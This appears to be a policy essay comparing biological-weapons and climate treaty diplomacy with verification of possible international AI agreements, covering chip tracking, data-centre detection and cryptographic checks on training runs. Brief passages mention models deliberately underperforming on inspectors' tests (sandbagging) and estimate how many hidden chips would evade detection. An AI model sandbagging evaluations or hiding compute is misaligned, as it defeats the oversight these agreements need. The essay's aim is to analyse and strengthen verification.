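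The United States objected that inspections would discover too little and reveal too much. These complaints are consistent, though critics found the combination odd, because they reflect the same trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found with missiles. Managed access makes this trade-off worse, because a host that can restrict access to protect a vaccine can also do so to hide a weapon. The American case was stronger than many of its critics admitted. It was weaker as a reason for abandoning the negotiations, because American negotiators under President Clinton had pressed for fewer and less intrusive visits, and the Bush administration offered no alternative system of inspection.

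Secret American work also made outsiders suspicious. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment. Both projects were meant to help the United States understand the threat, and the plant made only harmless bacteria. The Pentagon had shown how easily a small programme could be hidden, which supported American doubts about detection. But Washington would probably have called it a violation if inspectors had found a germ bomblet in a Russian laboratory.

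Other governments besides the United States had reservations. Russia wanted lists of agents and threshold quantities, which would have made legal definitions clearer but might have let a cheat stay just below the thresholds. China was wary of intrusive visits. Iran and several developing countries wanted an end to export controls on biological equipment, which the United States and its allies refused to give up. Many of these governments might have blocked or weakened the final text, but the United States rejected the draft first, in July 2001, and took the blame.

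### Sixty days in Geneva

For the next two decades the parties exchanged information and held expert meetings but did not negotiate on verification. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. The United Nations (2026) describes the group's task as including "possible legally-binding measures", so the United States had at least agreed to discuss such measures again.

The Convention has a support unit of four people, one of them added after the 2022 conference, while the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 500 staff. In February 2026 delegates agreed to expand the unit but left the new staff numbers blank until they knew what the unit would have to do, according to researcher Richard Guthrie's daily reports on the talks (CBW Events, 2026).

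The group works by consensus, so any country can block its report, and it had only about sixty working days over four years. By the end of its second-to-last session, in August 2026, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because agreement on any paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. Guthrie named Iran and Russia as the two countries that had objected in recent sessions. But the United States also raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding", and was the only country to oppose letting bodies such as the EU, which isn't a party, pay into a fund for cooperation.

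Trade is the most bitterly disputed subject. The Convention requires its parties to cooperate on peaceful biology, but *BWC Article X* (2025) explains that, without a protocol, each government decides what that cooperation involves. Some importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them equipment, while exporters want to keep the right to refuse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) says the issue was still deeply contested after the August session.

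Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The last scheduled session opened on 7 December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates to agree on the report that week so that the next review conference could adopt it in 2027 (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*).

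Even if the draft were adopted in full, it would not bring inspections. It would create a mechanism for cooperation and a body to review new science. It would also create another working group to develop verification measures, which might or might not be binding.

The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack, under an arrangement separate from the convention. This is the closest thing to an international inspectorate for biological weapons, but it covers only their use, so the experts can't look into a secret stockpile. In October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries asked Secretary-General Guterres to review the arrangement, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). In 2022 Russia had asked the Security Council to investigate American-funded laboratories in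 Ukraine, but only China voted with it.

### Trump's AI verification system

In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised most of the people who work on the treaty, because American governments had avoided discussing verification since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant".

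Very little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, written by a researcher who has attended the Convention's meetings for 29 years, reports that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. Three months after the speech, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, held a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA, but said only that it could "possibly support eventual verification measures". The Convention's annual meeting lasted one day that week because Russia had blocked its agenda.

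AI could probably help inspectors decide where to look. Inspectors in Iraq got their best evidence by comparing purchases with plausible needs, and software could do this for thousands of laboratories at once. But countries would still have to let inspectors into the buildings, and Russia or Iran would have to accept the judgement of a system that an American company had trained.

Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, doubted that AI could solve the verification problem but thought diplomats should still use the opportunity. He advised them to present a stronger Convention to Trump as a way to export American AI and show American leadership. This proposal uses national-interest framing to promote cooperation, and it may be the best way to get this administration's attention. But its most appealing parts, such as software for poorer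 countries, have the least to do with inspection. By August 2026, American diplomats in Geneva were questioning whether any verification measures should be legally binding.

### Self-interest or the nature of biology?

The Chemical Weapons Convention helps to separate the two explanations. It opened for signature in 1993, and its inspectors visit military sites and commercial factories. The United States, Russia, China and Iran belong to it, and they are no less self-interested about chemistry than about biology. Chemicals are dual use too, but an army needs tonnes of nerve agent to fight with, and it can't regrow a destroyed stock from a vial as it could with a pathogen. The United States and Russia also had large chemical stockpiles to destroy, so inspectors had a clear task. The difficulty of telling defensive from offensive biology therefore probably explains much of why only the chemical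 treaty has inspections.

The ambiguity of biology explains much less about the Soviet programme. The people who built Stepnogorsk knew what it was for, and the ambiguity only helped them hide it. The Soviet Union was also pursuing national advantage when it refused inspections in 1972 and kept its military laboratories closed afterwards. Both biology and national interest shaped the American decision of 2001. The doubts about detection came from the nature of biology, but the United States also wanted to protect companies and secret projects, and it gave those interests more weight than the chance of catching a large programme.

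Most of the disputes in 2026 were about sanctions, export licences and who may pay into a fund, rather than whether inspectors can recognise a weapon. In August the United States proposed deleting a sentence that mentioned the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that Chinese and American universities had helped to write. The guidelines require nothing of any government and reveal no secrets. Guthrie's report gives no reason for the proposal, but if the United States objected to the Chinese name, this is a small counterexample to the selective hypothesis, which predicts that governments won't turn down cooperation that requires no sacrifice from them.

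## What happened when climate diplomacy was built on national pledges?

A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions pays the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to other countries. It therefore has reason to let others make the cuts. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

Suppose ten equal countries can each cut emissions at a cost of $30 billion. Each cut prevents $100 billion of damage, spread evenly across the ten, so every country gains $10 billion from it. A country that cuts alone loses $20 billion. If all ten cut, each ends up $70 billion ahead after paying for its own cut. But if nine cut, the tenth can do nothing and gain $90 billion. In this ten-player prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by not cutting, whatever the others do, so nobody cuts and each misses out on the $70 billion.

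A country in this example would cut without any treaty if it kept more than $30 billion of the benefit for itself, or if new technology brought the cost below $10 billion. It would also cut if staying out led to penalties of more than $20 billion. Governments have tried to use all of these incentives, in three quite different agreements:

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
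| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must cut | All parties, with later deadlines for developing countries | Developed countries | Each country sets its own target |
| Binding targets | Yes | Yes | No, but countries must submit a target and report on progress |
| Trade measures against outsiders | Yes | No | No |
| United States | Ratified unanimously | Signed but never ratified | Joined in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, left in 2026 |

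### Montreal: worth doing alone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that companies once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer. The United States, which accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use, banned most CFC sprays in 1978. European governments did much less, partly to protect producers such as Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries. In Montreal in 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC use by 1998, and in 1990 they agreed to end it.

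Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) describes ozone loss and climate change as the same kind of problem, in which each country's cuts bring global benefits at a net local cost. American estimates from the 1980s don't support this description of ozone. Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, compared what Americans stood to gain and lose from each treaty, in billions of dollars:

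| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal, with all parties | 3,575 | 21 |
| Montreal limits, United States alone | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto, with all parties | 12 | 325 |
| Kyoto limits, United States alone | 0 | 325 |

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would have gained 65 times what it spent on the Montreal Protocol even if no other country had acted. The United States therefore had no reason to free-ride. It still wanted a treaty because other countries' emissions would have destroyed about half the ozone layer by 2100 whatever Americans did.

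President Reagan's officials disagreed about how far to go to protect the ozone layer until his Council of Economic Advisers found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost. This national-interest framing led to one of the most successful environmental treaties. But a guest post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog (2012) accuses Sunstein of rewriting history by giving cost-benefit analysis a role it never had. The dates partly support this objection. The United States had banned CFC sprays in 1978 and had pressed for international controls since 1983, well before the council's study. The study therefore wasn't why Washington cared about ozone, though it probably settled how strong the American position would be.

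### Substitutes, trade and money

The American figures can't explain why other countries joined. Part of the reason was that chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had called the ozone theory "purely speculative", but in 1986, after progress on substitutes, it backed international limits. A treaty would create a world market for the new chemicals and stop competitors from moving CFC production to countries without controls. ICI later reached the same conclusion, and the European position changed with it.

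Some Europeans suspected that Washington wanted strict controls because American companies had secretly developed substitutes. Xiao Qian thinks race framing leads governments to read a rival's precautions as strategic moves in this way. But the Europeans were allies who suspected a strategic motive without any talk of a race, and they still signed.

Developing countries used few CFCs and had less to gain from cutting them, but they wanted more refrigerators, which then relied on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years, and from 1990 a fund paid for their switch to other chemicals. Parties also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund was set up. National interest was therefore enough to make the United States lead, but Europe needed profitable substitutes, and poorer countries needed money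 and the threat of losing trade. The substitutes probably mattered most, because they kept costs low for everyone.

### Kyoto: a bad bargain on the same test

The Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, not from the US government, and are much less certain. Estimates of Kyoto's annual cost to an average American household by 2010 ranged from $70–110 in an early Clinton administration analysis to $2,700 in an industry-funded study. Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer, replied to Sunstein that cost-benefit analysis can't meaningfully be applied to climate change, and that far more activities cause climate change than ozone loss (Magraw (2008)). He has a point about the benefits, because estimates of them depend heavily on how much weight economists give to future generations and to small chances of catastrophe.

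Sunstein's argument depends only on the perception that Kyoto was a bad bargain, which American politicians of both parties clearly shared. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto meeting, the Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from new limits. Kyoto did exempt them, so American cuts would have achieved little. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that the treaty would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100.

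Other governments also pursued their own interests. Russia promised to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, but economic collapse had already reduced them to 70% of that level, so it had spare permits to sell. The European Union promised an 8% cut, but Germany was already 10% below its 1990 level, largely because East German industry had shut down. The United States promised a 7% cut and would have had to pay for most of it.

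President Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. Sunstein expected most EU countries to miss their targets, but all 36 countries that stayed in the treaty met their obligations for 2008–2012, nine of them with the help of purchased credits. Canada withdrew when it would otherwise have missed its target. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, because the targets did not bind the fastest-growing economies or the United States.

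The Montreal and Kyoto protocols are a useful test of national-interest framing because American politicians applied it to both. A Republican president supported Montreal and a Democratic one couldn't get Kyoto past the Senate, so party politics doesn't explain the difference. The outcome depended on whether the agreement on offer served the United States. Sunstein later wrote that the benefits of a sensible climate agreement would greatly outweigh its costs, as reported in Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012). Orszag and Dinan's *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* discusses how limits on developing countries and a worldwide price on carbon might have altered American perceptions.

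### Paris: everyone joins and sets their own target

In Paris in 2015, governments agreed instead that each country would write its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and submit a new one every five years. Countries are legally required to report their emissions and progress, but not to meet their targets. Because the targets weren't binding, President Obama could join without asking the Senate. To keep them that way, American negotiators held up the final session to change one "shall" to "should".

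Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, and the outlook has improved since. When governments adopted it, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expected warming of 3–3.5°C this century. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that in October 2026 UNEP projected 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries fully meet their pledges. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that annual growth in emissions has slowed from 1.7% between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025), UNEP gives the agreement a good deal of credit for this. But solar and wind power became cheap over the same years, and it is hard to say how much of that was due to the agreement.

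The pledges still fall far short of the agreement's goals of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C. UNEP says it is now too late to avoid passing 1.5°C. Returning to that level by 2100 would require cutting emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, and staying below 2°C would require cutting them by 24%. Countries have pledged cuts of 11–15%. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, puts the remaining gap in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes a year for the 1.5°C path and 6 billion for the 2°C path. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025.

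Many countries need stronger policies to meet their pledges, according to Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist summarising the report's findings. Those on track have typically chosen targets much weaker than what they would achieve on current trends. A free-rider problem should produce weak targets like these, because a country that sets its own target can promise what it was going to do anyway. Common reporting lets everyone see these shortcomings, but nobody can do much beyond criticising the government concerned.

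### The American exits

President Trump announced his first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in 2017, saying he was elected "to represent the citizens of Pittsburgh, not Paris". His second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. The United States is also due to leave the parent treaty, the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

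The selective hypothesis, that governments cooperate whenever it serves them and requires little, doesn't explain these exits well. Paris didn't oblige the United States to cut anything, and Trump could have replaced President Biden's pledge with one that changed nothing. He did object to paying for climate projects abroad, but the agreement set no fixed American contribution. By leaving, the United States gave up a say in the reporting rules that apply to China. In this case, the idea that international agreements are bad for America seems to have mattered more than anything the agreement required.

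The American withdrawal seems to have done limited damage so far. UNEP's projection of warming under the pledges is 0.1°C higher than a year earlier, which it attributes to the withdrawal (Naharnet, *US is a big reason for world losing ground*, 2026). In 2025 UNEP had found that lower emissions elsewhere would probably outweigh the American policy reversals (Tandon and Keating, *UNEP*, 2025). Other governments have been slow to submit new pledges, but not many have followed the United States out. Only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced 2035 targets by the September 2025 deadline (Health Policy Watch, *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*). About two thirds of countries had submitted new pledges when UNEP published its 2026 report.

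### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China made the Paris Agreement possible with a joint announcement in Beijing in November 2014. Obama said the United States would cut emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. Xi said China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and about a fifth of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then. The two governments were arguing about hacking and the South China Sea, but both wanted a climate deal. Xi faced public anger about smog, and the deal let Obama answer the Senate's old complaint that China was doing nothing.

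The announcement was useful because it made each government's plans easier to defend at home and removed other countries' best excuse for not making a pledge. Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, objected that the deal required nothing of China for 16 years, and he was right that neither side promised much beyond its existing plans.

The talks that followed were much less steady. They lapsed in Trump's first term and resumed under Biden in 2021. That year China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, warned that climate cooperation couldn't remain an "oasis" if the rest of the relationship was a desert. In August 2022 China suspended the talks after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. They restarted after Biden and Xi met that November, produced a joint statement in 2023 and stopped again after Trump returned to office.

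A dispute over Taiwan interrupted the talks in 2022, as the rivalry hypothesis would predict. But China continued its climate policy, and in 2023, for its own economic reasons, it installed more solar capacity than the United States had built in its history. Policies that each government would follow anyway are harder to interrupt than cooperation that depends on the two governments talking.

### Making free-riders pay

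"Climate Clubs" (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a way to get more than voluntary pledges from countries. Club members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions, such as $25 a tonne. They would also put a small uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the products' carbon content, to make staying out more expensive than joining. In Nordhaus's model of 15 regions, no large group of countries held together without penalties, but fairly low tariffs were enough to sustain a large club at a moderate carbon price. At $100 a tonne, even high tariffs were much less effective.

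In the ten-country example, suppose each member's tariff costs an outsider $3 billion. With six members, the tariffs cost an outsider $18 billion, less than the $20 billion it would lose by cutting emissions, so it stays out. With seven, they cost it $21 billion, so it joins. A club therefore needs enough large economies at the start, and it works only if outsiders don't retaliate with tariffs.

The closest real policy to Nordhaus's tariff is the EU's carbon border charge, which has applied to imports of goods such as steel and cement since January 2026. It covers only a few products and depends on their carbon content, so it puts much less pressure on other governments than his tariff would. But it gives exporting countries a reason to introduce carbon prices, since they can then collect the money themselves.

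Climate clubs rely on national interest rather than expecting governments to set it aside. To countries outside them, they also look a lot like economic rivalry, and China and India have both criticised the EU's carbon border charge as protectionist.

### Is free-riding the main problem?

Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue in "Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma" (2020) that climate policy depends mostly on conflicts inside each country between people who would lose from it, such as coal companies and their workers, and people who would gain. If governments had mainly worried about free-riding by other countries, they should have given up on the Kyoto Protocol when the United States, then the largest emitter, withdrew, but most ratified it anyway.

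This explains American policy well. The United States joined, left, rejoined and again left the Paris Agreement within a decade. Its national interest in a stable climate can't have changed that often, but the winning side in its domestic politics did. Trump's line about Pittsburgh makes more sense as an appeal to one of those sides than as a calculation about other countries' emissions.

This evidence is weaker as a case against the free-rider theory. In the ten-country example, each country does best by not cutting emissions, whatever the others do, so it has no reason to change its policy when another country leaves. The theory predicts that every country will do too little, which is consistent with the pledge gap. Free-riding probably explains why average effort is so low, and domestic conflict explains why effort differs so much between countries and between presidents.

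### When rivalry produces the public good

China has done more than any treaty to reduce the cost of cutting emissions, and it did so largely to build an export industry and reduce its dependence on imported oil. German subsidies created much of the early demand for solar panels in the 2000s. Chinese companies met that demand with the help of cheap loans, land and tax breaks, then expanded until they controlled more than 80% of every stage of panel manufacturing. Solar panel prices fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2020, and battery prices have fallen by a similar amount since 2010. Sadasivam (2025) describes China leading a race to build renewable energy while the United States withdrew.

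Many American and European solar companies failed as a result, and the United States has had tariffs on Chinese panels since 2012. In 2024 Biden raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100%. There were also concerns about forced labour in Xinjiang and about security, since a country that buys nearly all its panels and batteries from a rival could lose its supply in a crisis.

Tariffs made clean energy more expensive. John Helveston, Gang He and Michael Davidson estimated in *Nature* in 2022 that international supply chains had saved buyers of solar panels in the United States, Germany and China about $67 billion between 2008 and 2020. They expected panels to cost 20–25% more in 2030 if each country moved towards making its own.

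Rivalry with China also helped Biden argue for the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest American climate law, which subsidised factories for batteries, panels and electric cars. If Aklin and Mildenberger are right, such subsidies should last, because they create companies and workers with a reason to defend them. Most of the new factories were planned for Republican districts, but Congress repealed much of the law in 2025 with Republican votes. Trump, who was then president, talks about beating China at least as much as Biden did, so that goal didn't determine which industries Americans would subsidise.

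Competition in clean energy helps the climate because the products reduce emissions. A cheap solar panel can replace coal power even if its maker cares only about market share, and other countries benefit even if China wins the competition. Competing to build more capable AI doesn't necessarily make AI safer. A more capable model may be harder to control, and a company can win customers with it before anyone knows whether it is safe. Companies can profit from some kinds of safety, since businesses want AI that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data, but a buyer has much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

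Rivalry also makes cooperation easier on climate but harder on AI safety. In the ten-country example, competition between panel makers lowers the $30 billion that each country must spend, perhaps enough that it would cut emissions without a treaty. When AI developers are closely matched, competition gives each of them more to lose by delaying for safety testing.

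## Which lessons carry over to AI?

Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI policy from nuclear history. Her review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, groups them by the problem they address. Some cover how societies first try to control a transformative technology, and others cover how rival states manage the dangers of competing over it. A third group proposes international institutions and agreements, and a newer group deals with safety regulation within one country.

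Critics of the nuclear analogy mostly point to differences between AI and the bomb. A nuclear bomb is a weapon, while AI is a general-purpose technology. Inspectors can find uranium more easily than software. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled the bomb from the start. AI also changes faster than institutions do, and no event has persuaded governments of its dangers as Hiroshima did with the bomb.

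Hatz replies that the differences in an analogy can also be instructive, because if a nuclear policy would fail for AI, it is useful to know why. Several of the researchers she reviewed concluded that inspectors could not monitor AI software the way they monitor uranium, and focused instead on the chips that AI runs on.

This is a fair reply, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, since similarities and differences both count in its favour. Hatz also selected works that set out to learn from nuclear history, so sceptics are probably underrepresented in her sample. A comparison is more useful if it identifies which differences affect whether states can reach an agreement.

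### Six features compared

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Climate | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visibility of the activity | High for missile silos and large plants, low for warheads | Low, because a small weapons laboratory looks like any other | High, because fuel use gives good estimates of emissions | High for large data centres, low for software and small sites (disputed) |
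| Number of capable actors | Nine armed states | Many states and perhaps some groups | Every country, though a few emit most | A few companies, mostly in two countries (disputed) |
| Role of private firms | Contractors to governments | Large in medicine, small in weapons | Large, in both fossil fuels and their substitutes | They build nearly all frontier systems |
| Peaceful value | Electricity and medicine, fairly easy to separate from weapons | Vaccines and drugs, hard to separate from weapons | Fossil fuels still supply most energy | Very high, from the same chips and models that create the danger |
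| Who bears the harm | Countries at war and their neighbours | Victims of an attack, or everyone if a disease spreads | Everyone, and poor countries most | Particular victims or everyone (disputed) |
| Speed of change | Years to decades | Years | Decades | Months |

Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". That is true of models, which anyone can copy, but not of the largest data centres. The dispute is about how much dangerous work will need large data centres in a few years.

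The same question affects the number of capable actors, which is small enough today for a bargain like the one that produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the cost of building a dangerous model falls far enough, AI will look more like biology, where a small team can do serious harm.

Private firms could help or hinder an AI agreement. A government can't promise restraint on behalf of companies it doesn't regulate. But DuPont supported limits on ozone-destroying chemicals once it had substitutes to sell, and an AI company with a good safety record might also want rules that its competitors would find harder to meet.

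A broad ban on AI would also block its valuable peaceful uses. A power reactor can run on uranium that is useless for a bomb, and inspectors can measure the difference, but the same data centre can run hospital software in the morning and train a dangerous model in the afternoon.

Who would bear the harm depends on the danger. A cyberattack has particular victims and, like carbon emissions, may mostly harm other countries. Loss of control over an AI system could also harm the developer's own country, which gives even a selfish government a reason to be careful. Governments disagree about how likely loss of control is, and that disagreement matters more for an agreement than most of the technical differences.

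Diplomats spent six years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention before the talks collapsed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier AI systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold over six years of negotiations.

### What could inspectors check?

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) asked which AI agreements states could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed hard conditions, in which developers could split training between many small data centres, algorithms would improve quickly, and the rules would cover secret military uses. They concluded that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of such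 effort.

They were much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, for which they expected only limited verification even after five years. The promise that Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen about military decisions falls into this hard-to-verify category. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side had explained how the promise would work.

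Chips are the easiest part of AI to count, because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, according to figures cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million of the rest.

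Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI has located the buildings that house just 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones. A server could check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. But a rival would then learn where the chips are, and armies that depend on them won't want to reveal that.

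Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, but smaller ones are harder to spot. A site with 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip launched in 2022, uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs cooling towers that are unusual on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In one test, software for recognising data centres found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

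Satellite images reveal little that a rival couldn't already see, an advantage they also had in verifying the missile agreements of 1972. But they can't show what the computers inside a data center are doing. Power records have the same limitation, because training a model can look much like simulating the climate. To learn more, inspectors would have to enter the data center or get evidence from the computers themselves.

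### Checking a training run without seeing it

Harack and colleagues propose a way for a country to show that a training run followed the rules without handing over the model. It has four steps:

1. As the computers work, equipment in the data centre turns the code and data into short strings called cryptographic commitments. A string doesn't reveal the data, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the data later.
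2. The developer gives the strings to the other country and keeps the data.
3. Later, the developer loads the data into a neutral data centre that the two countries have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the strings.
4. The same computers test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the result.

Some AI chips already have security features that could produce the strings. But Ansari reports that the available versions don't work across many chips at once, and frontier training needs thousands. The alternative is to attach recording devices to the network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for such a device. Harack and colleagues think countries might install such equipment after several months of focused work, but say its cost and difficulty at scale are unknown.

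The neutral data centre would hold some of the most valuable secrets of both countries, so a single break-in could be disastrous, even though the other country is meant to learn only whether the developer has complied. Each side would also need to be sure that the other had not hidden anything in the equipment.

Inspectors could also test finished models, for example to see whether one could help someone make a biological weapon. The commitments would show that the developer had submitted the real model and not a weaker one, but they wouldn't reveal whether the model was deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The test questions would also have to stay secret, because a developer could train its model to pass them and because good questions about weapons contain dangerous knowledge. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on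 AI* that a reliable test result doesn't prove that the rule behind the test makes anyone safer.

### What works today

Ansari rated 20 methods by how ready they are. Several already work, including physical inspections, rough monitoring of electricity use, cloud companies' billing records, customs data and export controls. Software can recognise AI training in a cloud data centre with 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it on customers who are trying to hide their training.

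The methods that would help a treaty most are the least developed. Chips that count their own operations, mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off-switches all still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common. By that estimate, a decision made now would lead to widespread use between mid-2032 and late 2034.

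More access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for the missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. But inspections bring back the trade-off that made missile inspections so difficult, because inspectors who walk through a data centre may learn about its equipment and weak points.

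People may also reveal things that monitoring technology can't detect. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, all of which could start before new hardware is ready. Witnesses can be valuable, but they may take years to come forward. Vladimir Pasechnik's defection exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme fourteen years after the treaty banning such weapons came into force.

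There are fewer independent opinions here than reports. Aaron Scher co-wrote two of the reports and a draft treaty to halt superintelligence, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Harack and Baker reports. Ansari works separately but bases the ratings largely on the same literature.

### What would escape notice as costs fall?

Proving that a country has no secret AI project is much harder than checking one it has declared. Counting chips helps, because a country that has accounted for 95% of its chips can use at most 5% for a secret project. But this limit holds only if the total includes every chip the country has, and even a small hidden share may be enough for such a project.

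How much is enough depends on an agreement's limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposals. The strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, another sets the limit at 10²⁵, and two at 10²⁷. The table below estimates how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit, assuming each H100 performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second.

| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
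| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

A site with 1,000 chips could break the strictest limit in a month, and satellites would probably miss it. To break the loosest limit within a year, a country would need to hide nearly 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be difficult but can't rule it out. A loose limit is therefore far easier to verify, though it permits more dangerous models.

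Better algorithms will make the problem worse, because developers will need less computation to reach the same ability. If the computation required fell by two thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need 10²⁵ in a little over four years. An agreement that kept its original limit would then allow the model it was written to prevent. Lowering the limit would require inspectors to find much smaller sites.

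Tracking new chips should remain practical for longer because advanced chip factories are hard to build. This favours starting early. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the United States could use its export controls to test verification methods for a later agreement. Testing would improve them, but Beijing may not trust a system that Washington first built to keep chips out of China.

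### What could rivals share?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues) judges research on verification and shared protocols less risky for rivals than shared infrastructure and testing. One danger is that joint safety research can also make AI more powerful, because a safer model is often more useful. A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce better-rated ones. Testing carries a similar risk, because testers trying to find out the most a model can do look for ways to improve its performance, such as telling it to "think step by step". A rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models.

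Research on verification avoids much of this, because measuring how much computation someone used doesn't make a model more capable. It also has a good precedent in 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking a treaty. The main risk is that one side hides a flaw in the shared tools so it can cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

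Some of this work has begun. On 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen summit, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They were not writing on behalf of their governments, but officials will need people in both countries who have already worked through the problem together.

Protocols are even safer to share because they mostly record what both sides already know, but for the same reason they may achieve less. Tests for dangerous cyber or biological abilities would often be the most valuable thing to share, but they are also the tests governments most want to keep secret. Jeffrey Ding found something similar with nuclear locks. The United States could describe the locks in a speech while they were simple, but not once they had become part of a weapon's design.

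### Four proposals

The proposed US–China AI incident channel meets the main condition behind the 1963 hotline, because each government has a selfish reason to want warnings to arrive. Neither side has to give up a lead in AI. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American proposal left chip controls out of the talks. The two governments could therefore agree on the channel without first settling their hardest dispute, which is over those controls.

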